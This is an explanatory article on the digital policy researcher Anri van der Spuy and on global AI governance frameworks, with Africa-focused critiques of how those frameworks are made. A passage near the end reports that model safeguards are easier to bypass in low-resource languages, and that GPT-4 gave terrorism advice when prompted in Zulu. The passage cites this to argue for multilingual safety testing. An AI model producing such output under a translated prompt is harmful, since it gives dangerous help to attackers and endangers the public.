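# Anri van der Spuy on global AI governance and the Global South

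## Who Anri van der Spuy is and which AI frameworks are in dispute

Anri van der Spuy is a South African lawyer and digital policy researcher. She studies the effects of digital technology in poorer countries, mostly in Africa, and particularly the risks. For most of her career she has focused on who governs the internet, who can use it and who is harmed on it. According to her London School of Economics and Political Science profile page, *Anri van der Spuy*, her research now covers the risks of AI for underserved people in low- and middle-income countries, though none of the five publications selected there has AI in its title.

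Her work bears on a dispute about who makes the rules for AI. Since about 2019, governments and international organisations have produced a growing number of AI governance frameworks, which are principles, commitments or laws meant to guide how people build and use AI. Critics, many of them African, object that North America, Europe and China shape most of these texts and that African priorities, data and negotiators are underrepresented. Van der Spuy was working on internet governance years before the first AI summit. Her writing about the internet from those years is not a statement about AI, even where the concerns seem the same.

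### From media law to digital risk

Van der Spuy has a law degree from the University of Stellenbosch, and also studied journalism and then media, democracy and development in South Africa. She later took a master's in media and communications governance at LSE, according to LSE's older page *Anri Van der Spuy*, which dates from when she was a doctoral student. She is an admitted attorney of the High Court of South Africa. In 2013 and 2014 she wrote posts for an LSE policy blog, including one on contempt of court and another on open justice and the Oscar Pistorius case. By 2015 she was editing a series there on the UN's ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the meeting that gave rise to much of today's debate about internet governance.

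Van der Spuy's longest association is with Research ICT Africa, an institute in Cape Town. DataFirst's *Research ICT Africa* describes the institute's purpose as public-interest research on the digital economy, including the data African policymakers need to write their own rules. She managed the institute's Africa Digital Policy Project as a senior researcher and stayed on as a doctoral fellow while doing her PhD at LSE. She was a senior research associate there when she co-wrote Daily Maverick's *SA's digital IDs* (2025), an op-ed on South Africa's planned digital identity system.

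Van der Spuy's doctoral thesis, *Unveiling digital development risks* (2023), is the centre of her research. It examines digital identity systems that governments and donors promote as a development tool in Africa, and the contact-tracing apps that South Africa used during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using documents and long interviews with experts, she asked how the risks of such projects shape the way they unfold. She concluded that the people in charge tend to avoid defining the risks at all. A year later she was listed first among four authors on a risk framework for digital development projects, which Research ICT Africa's *Debugging development* presents as joint work with two partner organisations.

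As of June 2026 she was a visiting fellow at LSE's Africa institute, an independent consultant and still a senior associate of Research ICT Africa. Her work includes advising DataCipation, a programme on data governance and digital transformation run by the African Union Commission and the German government. REPHRAIN's *Anri van der Spuy*, an earlier profile from a British research centre, places the programme within GIZ, Germany's development agency. Because the African Union is one of the bodies now writing AI policy, this advisory role means she is not purely an outsider.

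She has also consulted for the UN system, including UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture; the International Telecommunication Union; the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy; and the World Bank. For UNESCO she wrote a 2017 study of participation in internet governance and, with the consultant David Souter, a 2019 guide to the agency's Internet Universality Indicators, a method for assessing how well the internet is developing in a country. There is a slight link between this work and one of the AI frameworks, because the preamble of UNESCO's 2021 AI Recommendation lists the indicators among the earlier texts that member states took into account.

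### Her advisory seats

Van der Spuy saw international rule-making from the inside through two advisory roles. One was with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that has worked since 2011 to protect free expression and other rights on the internet (DFRLab, *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition*, 2022). Its Advisory Network, made up of people from civil society, universities and companies, can send the governments advice unprompted or comment on draft statements when asked (Freedom Online Coalition, *Advisory Network*). An undated Daily Maverick author page, *Anri Van Der Spuy*, lists her as a member. Alison Gillwald, Research ICT Africa's executive director, now holds the institute's place on the coalition's own list, so van der Spuy has probably left the network.

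The other role came out of the Christchurch Call. In March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand and France brought governments and technology companies to Paris to sign commitments against terrorist content online. The following week, in the Daily Maverick op-ed *The Christchurch Call could potentially be used to clamp down* (2019), Van der Spuy described the Call as non-binding and voluntary and worried about how African governments might use it.

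The Call's origins help explain why researchers like her care so much about procedure. Governments negotiated the text with the large companies. They consulted civil society groups only once it was final, and allowed no changes, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation should be governed*. New Zealand and France then created an advisory network to address this. The Africa Digital Policy Project, which van der Spuy managed, is on the list of members published by the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation that also joined.

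So she has been an insider, but in a consultative role. Members of such networks can comment and object, but governments decide what to sign. She has also studied participation, in a 2021 paper with Pablo Agüera Reneses on the first fifteen years of the Internet Governance Forum. Africa Portal's *Anri van der Spuy* lists the paper under a title that begins "Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism".

### Two terms the argument depends on

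Multistakeholder governance is rule-making in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part. It is usually contrasted with multilateral governance, in which only states negotiate. Internet policy developed with the multistakeholder model, and AI policy has borrowed the term. The word can suggest more influence than participants may have, because taking part can mean anything from drafting the text to receiving a copy of it.

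The "Global South" means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Some authors prefer "Global Majority", since most people live there. The term is more political and economic than geographical, so it includes India but not Australia. China is hard to classify because it has long counted as a developing country by income, and its diplomats present it as one, yet it is a power in AI whose companies and proposals other countries have to take into account. Critics who say that "North America, Europe and China" shape AI governance count China among the rule-makers.

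### What the frameworks are

The frameworks differ in age, origin and subject, and above all in whether anybody has to obey them.

| Framework | Who issued it | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD Council | May 2019; revised 2023 and 2024 | Not binding |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO General Conference | November 2021 | Voluntary |
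| Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | October 2023 | A proposal; not binding |
| Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit | November 2023 | Not binding |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council of the EU | In force August 2024 | Binding law, including for many foreign companies |
| Continental AI Strategy | African Union | July 2024 | Not binding on member states |
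| International network of AI safety institutes | Participating governments | First met November 2024 | No power over companies or states |
| New Delhi Declaration | Governments and organisations at India's AI Impact Summit | February 2026 | Not binding |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly | First held July 2026 | A forum; cannot bind anyone |

### Principles

In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law and human rights; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. Five further recommendations to governments cover national policy and international cooperation, including funding research and preparing workers for change.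 The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 to clarify that it covers systems that generate text and images. In 2024 it added, among other changes, that people should be able to override or shut down a system that threatens undue harm.

OECD Recommendations have no legal force. Countries that adhere to one make a political commitment, and the other adherents expect them to do their best to implement it. In June 2019, the month after the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, the leaders of the G20 welcomed AI principles drawn from it. The G20 includes South Africa, India, Brazil and China, which are not OECD members. A voluntary text can therefore become the starting point for countries outside the body that wrote it, which is a large part of why critics who want different rules bother with voluntary texts.

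UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its General Conference adopted in November 2021, is longer and more ambitious. It covers eleven policy areas, including data, gender, culture, education, health and the environment, and recommends that states assess the ethical impact of AI systems. It also gives specific attention to low- and middle-income countries, which the preamble describes as underrepresented in the AI ethics debate until then. Member states agreed to apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". They may pass laws to give it effect but face no penalty if they don't.

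### Safety summits and institutes

A different line of work began in November 2023, when the British government invited other governments to Bletchley Park to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories expressed particular concern about misuse, loss of human control, and what such models could do in cybersecurity and biotechnology. These are model risks, which come from what a system can do. Deployment risks come from how and where people use a system, for instance when it discriminates against job applicants or fails in a local language. The Declaration covers both kinds and mentions bias, privacy, housing, employment and the digital divide, but its closing agenda is about frontier safety, with plans to build shared scientific evidence and develop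 policies and tests based on it.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", but the text creates no duties. The summit still led to new institutions. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the British government had launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body to test models and do safety research, and had announced a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Other governments founded their own institutes. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of these governments agreed to cooperate, and their network first met in San Francisco that November. The institutes compare methods for testing models, but the network has no authority to keep a model off the market. Several members have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

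The summits shifted the same way. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and New Delhi hosted an "AI Impact Summit" a year later. The Indian hosts centred their declaration on sharing the benefits of AI fairly, according to *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) by News On AIR, part of India's public broadcaster. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which is non-binding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The non-binding approach did not originate in the final bargaining, since a revised draft in the files of the Council of the EU already referred to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

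### Law that reaches abroad

Unlike the other frameworks in the table, the EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its duties have been taking effect in stages since February 2025. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Fines for the worst breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

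The Act can apply to companies based outside the EU. A firm in Nairobi that sells CV-screening software to an employer in Munich has to comply, and a firm outside the EU may have to comply if a client uses its system's results inside the EU. But a job applicant in Nairobi whom the same software rejects for a post with a Kenyan employer gains no rights under the Act. The Act can also affect African states indirectly, though they have no vote on it. Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to build a separate product for each market, and governments elsewhere copy the European text. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect".

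### China, the African Union and the United Nations

China has strict AI rules at home, but internationally it has only made proposals. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls for developing countries to have a greater voice and for the UN to have a governing role. In July 2025 the Chinese government followed it with an action plan and proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. The language is close to that of many Global South critics, but it is unclear whether such an organization would increase the influence of African governments or mainly that of China.

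The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is the only framework in the table that African governments wrote for themselves. The Union's Executive Council of ministers endorsed it in Accra in July 2024. The strategy treats AI first as a tool for development in areas such as farming, health and education. It also calls for investment in skills, data and computing, and for protection against harm. It guides member states in drafting national policies but does not require them to draft any, and it does not bind foreign companies.

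The newest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting at which governments and others discuss civilian uses of AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a scientific panel on AI, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. At that meeting, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired and van der Spuy had once advised, wanted "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Rösti added that the UN should set an example in its own practice, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported, and named the participation of developing countries as a theme for the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

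## Van der Spuy's case: who writes the rules and who bears the risks

Very little of what van der Spuy has published is about AI. Her older LSE page lists 34 publications from 2013 to 2020, on subjects from media law to the gig economy, and none has AI in its title. Since then she has written mostly about digital identity and the risks of development projects. AI comes up once in Research ICT Africa's summary of the 2024 risk framework, as an example of how people use the word "risk". Her research interests now include AI, but the forthcoming paper listed on her current LSE profile is about the African Union's data policy.

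Van der Spuy does not make the case against the AI frameworks in any single text. She has a fairly consistent argument about digital technology in general, but its points are spread across texts about different technologies. She argues that a small group chooses a technology or drafts a rule to address the problems it worries about, and takes its own conditions for granted. When the result does damage elsewhere, the people there have to cope with it, though nobody consulted them.

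### Who is in the room

In a 2017 post about her UNESCO study, van der Spuy credited the internet's success partly to multistakeholder participation, which had brought in many perspectives and left no single body in control. She worried that this model was under strain as the internet became more important and governments and companies both wanted more say. Companies often stayed away from the open forums or took part less transparently, which she thought made the forums less legitimate.

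Four years later she raised the same question about digital identity. Research ICT Africa and India's Centre for Internet & Society had worked with local researchers to study identity systems in ten African countries, and van der Spuy summed up the results on an LSE blog. The researchers found crowded and disorganised systems, opaque dealings between states and companies, and friction with some donors' agendas. She concluded that Africa needed an agenda for digital identity "defined by Africans". She also thought African governments could learn more from one another than from the usual models, Estonia and India. Since India is also in the Global South, her objection is to imported designs in general.

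### Whose problems the rules address

In June 2021 she spoke to a network of African policymakers, consumer advocates and companies about what she called a data disconnect. According to Research ICT Africa's *Anri van der Spuy on technologies of risk and more* (2021), she described the Global North as cynical about data and the Global South as more optimistic and focused on using data for development. If that is right, rules based mainly on Northern worries will leave out much of what African governments want, which is help using data at all.

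She has reservations about the optimists' view, though. In the same talk she described a "digital inequality paradox", in which more digital technology leads to more inequality. She returned to the subject in the 2025 Daily Maverick op-ed on South Africa's digital ID, written with her Research ICT Africa colleagues Jamie Fuller and Alison Gillwald. They warned of "technology theatre", where governments and others show off new technology to distract from serious policy problems. African governments can also neglect African priorities, and more seats at international meetings would not fix that.

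### Whose conditions the designers assume

A system that works well where nearly everyone has documents, a smartphone and a connection can fail badly elsewhere. In 2020 van der Spuy put the share of South Africans offline at 46%. She writes in *Introducing the ‘Digital ID Dispatches from Africa’ series* that more than 40% of the people in the world without ID reportedly live in Africa. The 2025 op-ed puts the number at 470 million in sub-Saharan Africa alone. If a government requires a digital ID to see a doctor or open a bank account, people without documents or a connection may lose services they could use before.

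The op-ed cites Uganda's digital ID as one example, which reportedly locked many women and older people out of public services. Another is South Africa, where the social security agency introduced biometric checks in 2024 and wrongly cut off hundreds of very poor people who could not complete the online process. They were a small share of the millions who receive grants, but they depended on the money.

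Van der Spuy and her co-authors also reported gains. The World Bank estimates that Uganda saves about $7 million a year by checking civil servants against its ID database, and Malawi reportedly saved $44 million by merging its voter and ID systems. These savings are hard to weigh against the harm to people who are excluded, because the money goes to the state and the op-ed includes no estimate of that harm.

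### Who ends up with the harm

Van der Spuy made this part of the argument most fully in her doctoral thesis. She found that the powerful parties in a digital development project tend to ignore its risks, play them down or relabel them as someone else's. She used the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "organised irresponsibility" for a situation in which many bodies help to create a risk and none answers for it. Where regulation is weak, individuals then have to manage the risk themselves. The intended beneficiaries of development become what she calls "risk beneficiaries".

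Her documents and interviews are good evidence of how institutions handle risk, but weaker evidence of how much harm people suffer, because she interviewed experts rather than users.

Her more recent research on data-driven climate projects comes closest to AI. In Research ICT Africa's *Reinterpreting risk at the Data for Policy conference* (2025), her co-author gave the example of a platform that uses satellite and sensor data to advise farmers. A government promotes it as a response to climate change, while a foreign company runs it and manages the data. If biased data leads to poor advice, or if small farmers can't use the platform, no one is clearly accountable. The co-author did not mention AI, but such platforms commonly use machine learning, and critics raise the same problems about AI deployment.

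### The Christchurch Call

The Christchurch Call, the 2019 pledge against terrorist and violent extremist content online, is the clearest example of a rule that might do harm outside the setting it was made for. When van der Spuy discussed it in her Daily Maverick op-ed, 18 governments and eight large technology companies had signed it. Senegal was the only African country among them.

Van der Spuy thought the pledge's aim might be laudable but had doubts about its procedure and content. The day before the signing, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, spent several hours with academics and civil society groups. They told her, for example, that removing content is often impractical and can destroy evidence of war crimes. Van der Spuy pointed out that almost all of the problems they raised concerned online platforms in general. The governments had focused on one kind of harm after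 one attack, and the pledge didn't cover most others.

She worried most about how governments in Africa might use the pledge. A commitment to fight extremist content may lead a company to take down a video in a country with strong courts, but where courts are weak, a government can use it as a respectable reason to block a whole platform that the opposition is using. She wrote that African governments had too often used the risks of online platforms to justify shutting down the internet or taxing its use. She also pointed to Sri Lanka, which had blocked some social media after the Easter bombings a few weeks earlier.

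These examples all came before the Call, so they show that governments already had excuses without it. The Call also commits its supporters to human rights and a free and open internet. But the commitment is voluntary, and later events in Senegal suggest that Van der Spuy was right to worry. In June 2023 and again in February 2024, the Senegalese government cut mobile internet during political unrest and blamed hateful and subversive messages online. Officials cited the messages rather than the Call, so this supports her fear that governments would use online content as an excuse more than her fear about the Call itself.

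She asked instead for a broader discussion of platform harms, with particular attention to the people and regions most at risk, before governments rushed into new rules. She did not want to leave things to the companies, since she thought self-regulation was working badly. She wanted African policymakers to build institutions and skills, because new users with low literacy find it harder to recognise, check or report harmful material. These proposals are sensible but vague. She did not propose a clause against using the Call to justify shutdowns, which would have met her concern more directly.

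### Data colonialism

Nick Couldry, a professor at LSE, and Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, set out the idea of data colonialism in their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection*. They argue that companies now take data from human life and use it to make a profit, and compare this to how colonial powers took land and resources. Van der Spuy interviewed them for a three-part LSE series in early 2020 and asked in the second part whether data colonialism treats everyone alike.

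Van der Spuy started from a South African campaign, #DataMustFall, which had pushed since 2016 for cheaper mobile data. The campaign had some success, and in December 2019 the country's Competition Commission recommended measures to bring prices down. She argued that cheaper data brings more poor people online, where companies can profile them, and that they may be less prepared for this than richer users. She also suggested that people offline may still produce some data without knowing it.

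Couldry answered that his argument was "at no point against basic connectivity", but said that "data works to discriminate" and that some people are much more dependent on these systems and vulnerable to them. Algorithms can discriminate in ways that are harder to see or challenge than offline discrimination. In their book, he and Mejias argue that digital powers press poorer countries to open their digital borders. These powers may oppose privacy rules or data localisation laws, which require companies to keep data in the country. They may also apply pressure through trade agreements or apparent philanthropy, such as Facebook's Free Basics service. Van der Spuy named China alongside the United States as a country that benefits from taking in other countries' data, so on this account China is not simply an ally of the Global South.

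They also discussed remedies. The technology writer Jaron Lanier has proposed paying people for their data, and thinks a small family could earn about $20,000 a year. Van der Spuy asked whether a family's data would be worth as much in the Global South as in the North. Couldry and Mejias rejected payment altogether, because it would mean accepting the extraction. Mejias proposed that countries nationalise data as a public resource. Van der Spuy titled the last interview "Should we nationalise data?"

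Her own view seems more cautious than theirs. In her late 2021 post on digital identity, van der Spuy warned that the new systems might bring "what some call data colonialism", with the profits going mainly to companies outside Africa. But she also wrote that African calls for data localisation tended to rest on "somewhat flawed perceptions" of what data is. In her June 2021 talk, she gave data colonialism as an example of the North's cynicism about data. She accepts much of the diagnosis without committing to the remedies. The diagnosis needs more evidence, because her article on inequality contains no estimate of how much data leaves South Africa or what it is worth.

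### What she proposes

Her main remedy is for people to take part early, while they can still change the outcome. For digital identity, she wanted the intended users involved from the first idea, "not as an afterthought", and she wanted governments, companies and civil society to work together on funding as well as design. With the Christchurch Call, by contrast, civil society groups saw the text only when it was final.

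Her 2017 UNESCO study gave four examples of participation that she thought worked. In Brazil, participation led to a law on rights online, the Marco Civil da Internet. In Kenya, the KICTANet network made participation a regular part of digital policymaking. In South Korea, several groups jointly brought a constitutional challenge to a law that made people use their real names online. The fourth was an Internet Governance Forum working group on women's safe access to the internet. In the first three, people outside government could affect a law, a policy or a court case, which is much more than commenting on a finished text.

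However, four favourable examples can't show how often the approach works. Two of the study's supporters also had some interest in a positive answer, because they use the multistakeholder model themselves. According to UNESCO's *Towards Meaningful Multistakeholder Mechanisms in Internet Governance* (2017), the agency launched the study with support from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation.

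The model can also favour people with money. A large company can send staff to every meeting, while a small African organisation may struggle to pay for one flight. The study asked whether participation was "a mere fig leaf" that helped companies to avoid accountability, and what happens when some participants become too powerful. Van der Spuy left these as questions in her summary. She criticised companies for their lack of transparency but did not propose a limit on their influence or a fund for poorer participants.

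Attendance at the Internet Governance Forum suggests that open participation is fragile. Civil society's share of participants fell from 24% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, according to CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. Many groups were reluctant to travel to Saudi Arabia, the 2024 host, or to appear to support it, because of its record on digital rights. Even the 24% may have included few people from the Global South, since CADE says it is hard to tell how many participants come from there.

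Van der Spuy also worked with David Souter and several research organisations to develop UNESCO indicators that countries can use to assess whether their internet respects human rights, is open, is accessible to all and has multistakeholder governance. UNESCO began by asking the public what to measure. In its 2017 leaflet *Let's assess and improve the Internet*, it promised to publish draft indicators later that year and then ask for comments again. The 2019 version has 303 indicators, 109 of them marked as core. Assessments are voluntary, and UNESCO does not use the results to rank countries. An assessment can give a government better evidence to take into international negotiations, but it cannot make the government act on the findings, and it gives the country no extra vote.

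The 2024 risk framework is for individual projects. Van der Spuy and her co-authors define risk as an uncertain outcome that may be good or bad, and they judge outcomes by whether they protect or set back human rights. As Research ICT Africa explains, this does not mean giving good and bad outcomes equal weight, and it is probably wiser to spend more on preventing harm. Including benefits could make it easier for a government to excuse the harms, but the framework includes them because good and bad effects often come from the same system, so it helps to study them together. India's Aadhaar ID, for instance, kept some poor people from getting food rations but also made it easier to deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

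In their work on climate projects, van der Spuy and her co-author plan to list the risks in each case, identify everyone involved and assign responsibility for managing each risk. They will use Research ICT Africa's After Access surveys, which are nationally representative and show who does and doesn't use digital services. Assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong is her most direct answer to organised irresponsibility, though it depends on governments and vendors agreeing to the list.

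### Does the argument carry over to AI?

The Internet Society's *Internet Governance* (2025) gives several reasons why the multistakeholder model suits the internet, and some of them clearly apply to AI. Decisions about AI affect people in many countries, rights and responsibilities overlap across borders, and nobody has all the necessary expertise.

But the Internet Society also points to shared resources, and to the fact that decisions only work if people accept them. The internet depends on thousands of separate networks using the same technical standards, so whoever writes a standard needs the operators to adopt it. By contrast, an AI company can train a model without the agreement of Kenya or Senegal, and the EU can enforce the AI Act without it. African governments and civil society groups therefore have less bargaining power over AI than over the internet's technical rules, and an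 invitation to take part may give them less influence.

Her argument works best for the risks of deploying AI. A government that wants to use AI to check welfare claims faces much the same questions as one that wants a digital ID. It needs to know whose data the system learned from, who will be unable to use it and who will correct mistakes. Officials can ask the people affected before signing a contract. Her warning about the Christchurch Call also applies fairly well to AI, because a government could cite AI-generated disinformation as a reason to block social media during an election. This extends what she wrote in 2019, when her subject was online platforms.

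Van der Spuy's argument works less well for model risks, such as a system helping someone build a weapon. People in poorer countries have as much at stake in these risks as anyone else, so they have a good claim to be heard. But surveys of internet use and early consultation with users won't show whether a model is dangerous. That takes technical testing and access to the model, which her remedies don't cover.

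Tombe (2026) makes a similar argument about AI directly in *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Tombe argues that Africa is more exposed to the harms of AI and has limited influence over how AI is governed globally. Tombe considers global governance insufficient and calls for stronger national and regional responses as well. Van der Spuy, Fuller and Gillwald took a similar approach to digital ID in 2025, looking to South Africa's constitution, administrative law and Information Regulator for protection.

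## Other critics from Africa and the wider Global South

Several critics, including some of van der Spuy's colleagues, have written about AI much more directly than she has. They agree with her that African countries have too little influence over digital rules. They disagree about whether Africa most needs better testing of AI systems, control of its own data and infrastructure, or a say in how companies build the most powerful models.

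### Research ICT Africa's submission to the UN

Before the UN adopted its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, Research ICT Africa made a long submission on what a just compact would mean for Africa. The preface lists fifteen authors, starting with Alison Gillwald. Van der Spuy is not among them, so the submission presents the institute's positions and not hers.

The authors argue that AI adds to existing inequality. People who are offline, or barely online, leave little data. Companies train their systems on everybody else's data, and the systems work badly for the missing people or discriminate against them. Better ethical design may remove some of the bias, but it can't fix a problem that starts with who can afford to be online. They therefore want economic regulation that spreads the gains from data, as well as rules that prevent harm. They also point to the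 Africans who clean training data and moderate content, who have little bargaining power because employers can easily replace them.

The submission recommends that governments invest in connectivity, open data and skills, and that donors fund infrastructure without taking over AI policy. It also recommends making the few companies leading AI development accountable to public authorities for current and future risks, but does not specify which authorities. Its most concrete proposal is a digital solidarity fund for public data, financed by 1% of domain name registration fees worldwide. If there are about 370 million registered names at roughly $10 a year each, the fund would receive less than $40 million a year, enough for many surveys but very little AI infrastructure.

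Van der Spuy's view is close to this, since she also writes about the digital inequality paradox and co-wrote a 2019 paper whose title calls the internet a "global public good" (listed on her older LSE page).

### What safety institutes test

Orembo helped write the UN submission and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She makes a narrower argument in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). AI safety institutes mostly test whether a frontier model can deceive people, act on its own, or help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Orembo calls these "legitimate concerns" but thinks the institutes give them too much weight compared with the deployment risks that already threaten livelihoods in Africa.

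A model can pass every safety test and still do harm in another country, because the institutions there are different. A transparency report may achieve nothing where there are no journalists to read it, no regulator able to investigate and no court able to order the company to pay. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare systems that leave people no way to appeal.

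She also cites the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which reported that machines had mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". This is a good example of the harm she has in mind, but it also shows that the two kinds of risk overlap. Although the harm occurs in a clinic, the mistake is a flaw in the model that a laboratory in London could find by testing the right language. The welfare case is different because testing a model would not give anyone a right of appeal.

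Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few of Africa's 54 countries could afford their own. It would test imported systems and pool scarce experts, and she wants civil society groups involved because they often notice harms first. She thinks Africa needs to produce its own safety evidence, which taking part in existing meetings would not provide. The institute could catch the translation error, but it would do less for the welfare claimant because Orembo does not propose letting it stop a government from using a system.

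Like van der Spuy, Orembo thinks powerful institutions define risk in ways that leave out the people who bear it, but she adds the technical testing that van der Spuy's remedies lack.

### African institutions within the safety agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) accepts more of the existing agenda. Its 25 authors include Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa. The paper takes its categories of risk (malicious use, malfunction, and wider effects on society) from the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, and illustrates them with African cases. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories. OpenAI banned the accounts of a supposed youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. Fraudsters in Ghana also trick people into sending mobile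 money by impersonating their relatives with deepfakes.

The paper's best argument for joining the safety debate is that African evidence can still affect which methods become standard. Frontier models carry risks for everyone, and researchers are still working out how to identify and reduce them.

They want a human rights approach to AI policy, public education and an African AI Safety Institute. The institute would test locally developed models and try to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models too. They also propose an annual African Union forum, with an initial mandate of at least ten years, that would negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent. This may be their most useful idea, because a single African country is a small customer for a large AI company and easier to ignore than the Union's 55 members together.

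Their proposed early warning system is riskier. It would look for deepfakes and organised disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio in real time. They want it tested in more than 25 African languages and hope it would let the authorities act quickly. But they warn that many African leaders don't tolerate opposition, and that activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear the misuse of facial recognition cameras. Beyond a general commitment to human rights, they don't explain how to stop the same leaders from misusing the warning system.

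They share van der Spuy's concern for human rights and participation, but her 2019 warning about governments that use harmful content as an excuse for censorship applies to this part of the plan.

In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), two of whom are cited above, suggest a quicker route. They want the new Africa AI Council to bring existing experts together at once and then set up a permanent task force. The council comes from Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries and various partners. They think building national institutions would be too slow, since it could take one or two years.

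They give a strong reason for rich countries to care as well. Users can more easily get around a model's safeguards in languages with little training data, and GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when researchers prompted it in Zulu. Anyone with translation software could try the same, so testing in Zulu protects people far beyond South Africa. The choice of host is more doubtful, because they expect the council to focus on growing the AI industry and to avoid heavy regulation. Its safety experts may therefore have a hard time when they recommend against a product.

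Van der Spuy has also urged African governments to learn from one another about digital identity, but she has not proposed a regional body of this kind.

### Structural critics

Other critics doubt that new safety institutes would change much, because they think the main problem is who has power over money, law and technology.

Ahmed, in *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*, starts with a familiar criticism of foreign aid, that Western helpers present themselves as rescuers and overlook both local abilities and the inequalities they benefit from. Ahmed sees the same pattern in AI policy, where Western governments export their rules as "golden standards" and other countries copy them even where they fit badly. Those countries then rely on foreign experts to make the rules work, so they build less expertise of their own and need outside help again the next time.

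Ahmed also criticises privileged, well-funded South Africans who speak abroad as the voice of Africa. The essay names no person or organisation, so it isn't evidence against any particular researcher. But it does raise a problem with measuring representation by counting African delegates, since some may represent very few people.

Ahmed proposes more places and funding for people from the Global Majority in AI forums, support for local experts, and "ethical pluralism", which means that global rules should allow for different moral traditions. Ethical pluralism needs limits, because a government could use it to dismiss privacy or free expression as Western ideas. Ahmed does not say which principles should apply everywhere.

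Van der Spuy also objects to imported designs, but in her work on digital identity she puts more emphasis on practical problems, such as missing documents and poor connections, than on colonial attitudes.

In *TWAILing AI Governance*, Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) turn to international law. Jake Okechukwu Effoduh teaches technology law in Toronto, and Miracle Okumu Mudeyi was training as an advocate in Kenya. TWAIL stands for Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of legal scholars who argue that international law appears neutral but keeps poorer countries in a weaker position.

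Effoduh and Mudeyi's strongest example is the bilateral investment treaty, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Such treaties often let a company bring a claim against a government whose new law damages its investment. A country could therefore gain more influence in AI negotiations, pass the data law it wants and still end up in arbitration. If this happens often, a seat at an AI summit is worth much less than it seems. However, Effoduh and Mudeyi cite no case of a company using a treaty to defeat an African law on data or AI.

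They want international law to recognise data sovereignty, so that states can claim their data as newly independent countries once claimed their oil and minerals. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can copy data without taking it away, and a state that keeps its own copy may still earn nothing from it. They also call for more joint AI research among countries of the Global South and a UN treaty that gives those countries fair representation in the bodies that set technical standards.

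Van der Spuy shares their worry about foreign companies profiting from African data, but she has been more sceptical about the case for keeping data at home.

Obia (2025), in *The politics of locationality*, supplies more data than the other two. He argues that governments gain power over AI when the leading companies are headquartered in their territory. The companies must obey local law, including the political values it contains, and they then sell the resulting products worldwide. When Obia asked the Chinese assistant DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square, it refused to answer and cited the laws and culture it operated under.

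Obia combined three listings into a set of 234 large AI companies. The United States had 171 of them and Africa had none. Africa also had none of the 626 notable AI models he counted, and it held 157 of about 250,000 AI patents, roughly 0.06%.

These numbers show how little of the industry is in Africa, but they don't show that the location of companies' headquarters explains who sets the rules. India had 14 companies on the list and China only seven, yet China has much more influence over AI norms. The EU can impose rules on American companies because they want to sell to Europeans. The terms of use that Obia cites are mixed evidence. OpenAI's specified Californian law, but those for Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, specified the law of Singapore. Obia accepts that other factors matter, and market size is probably one of the most important.

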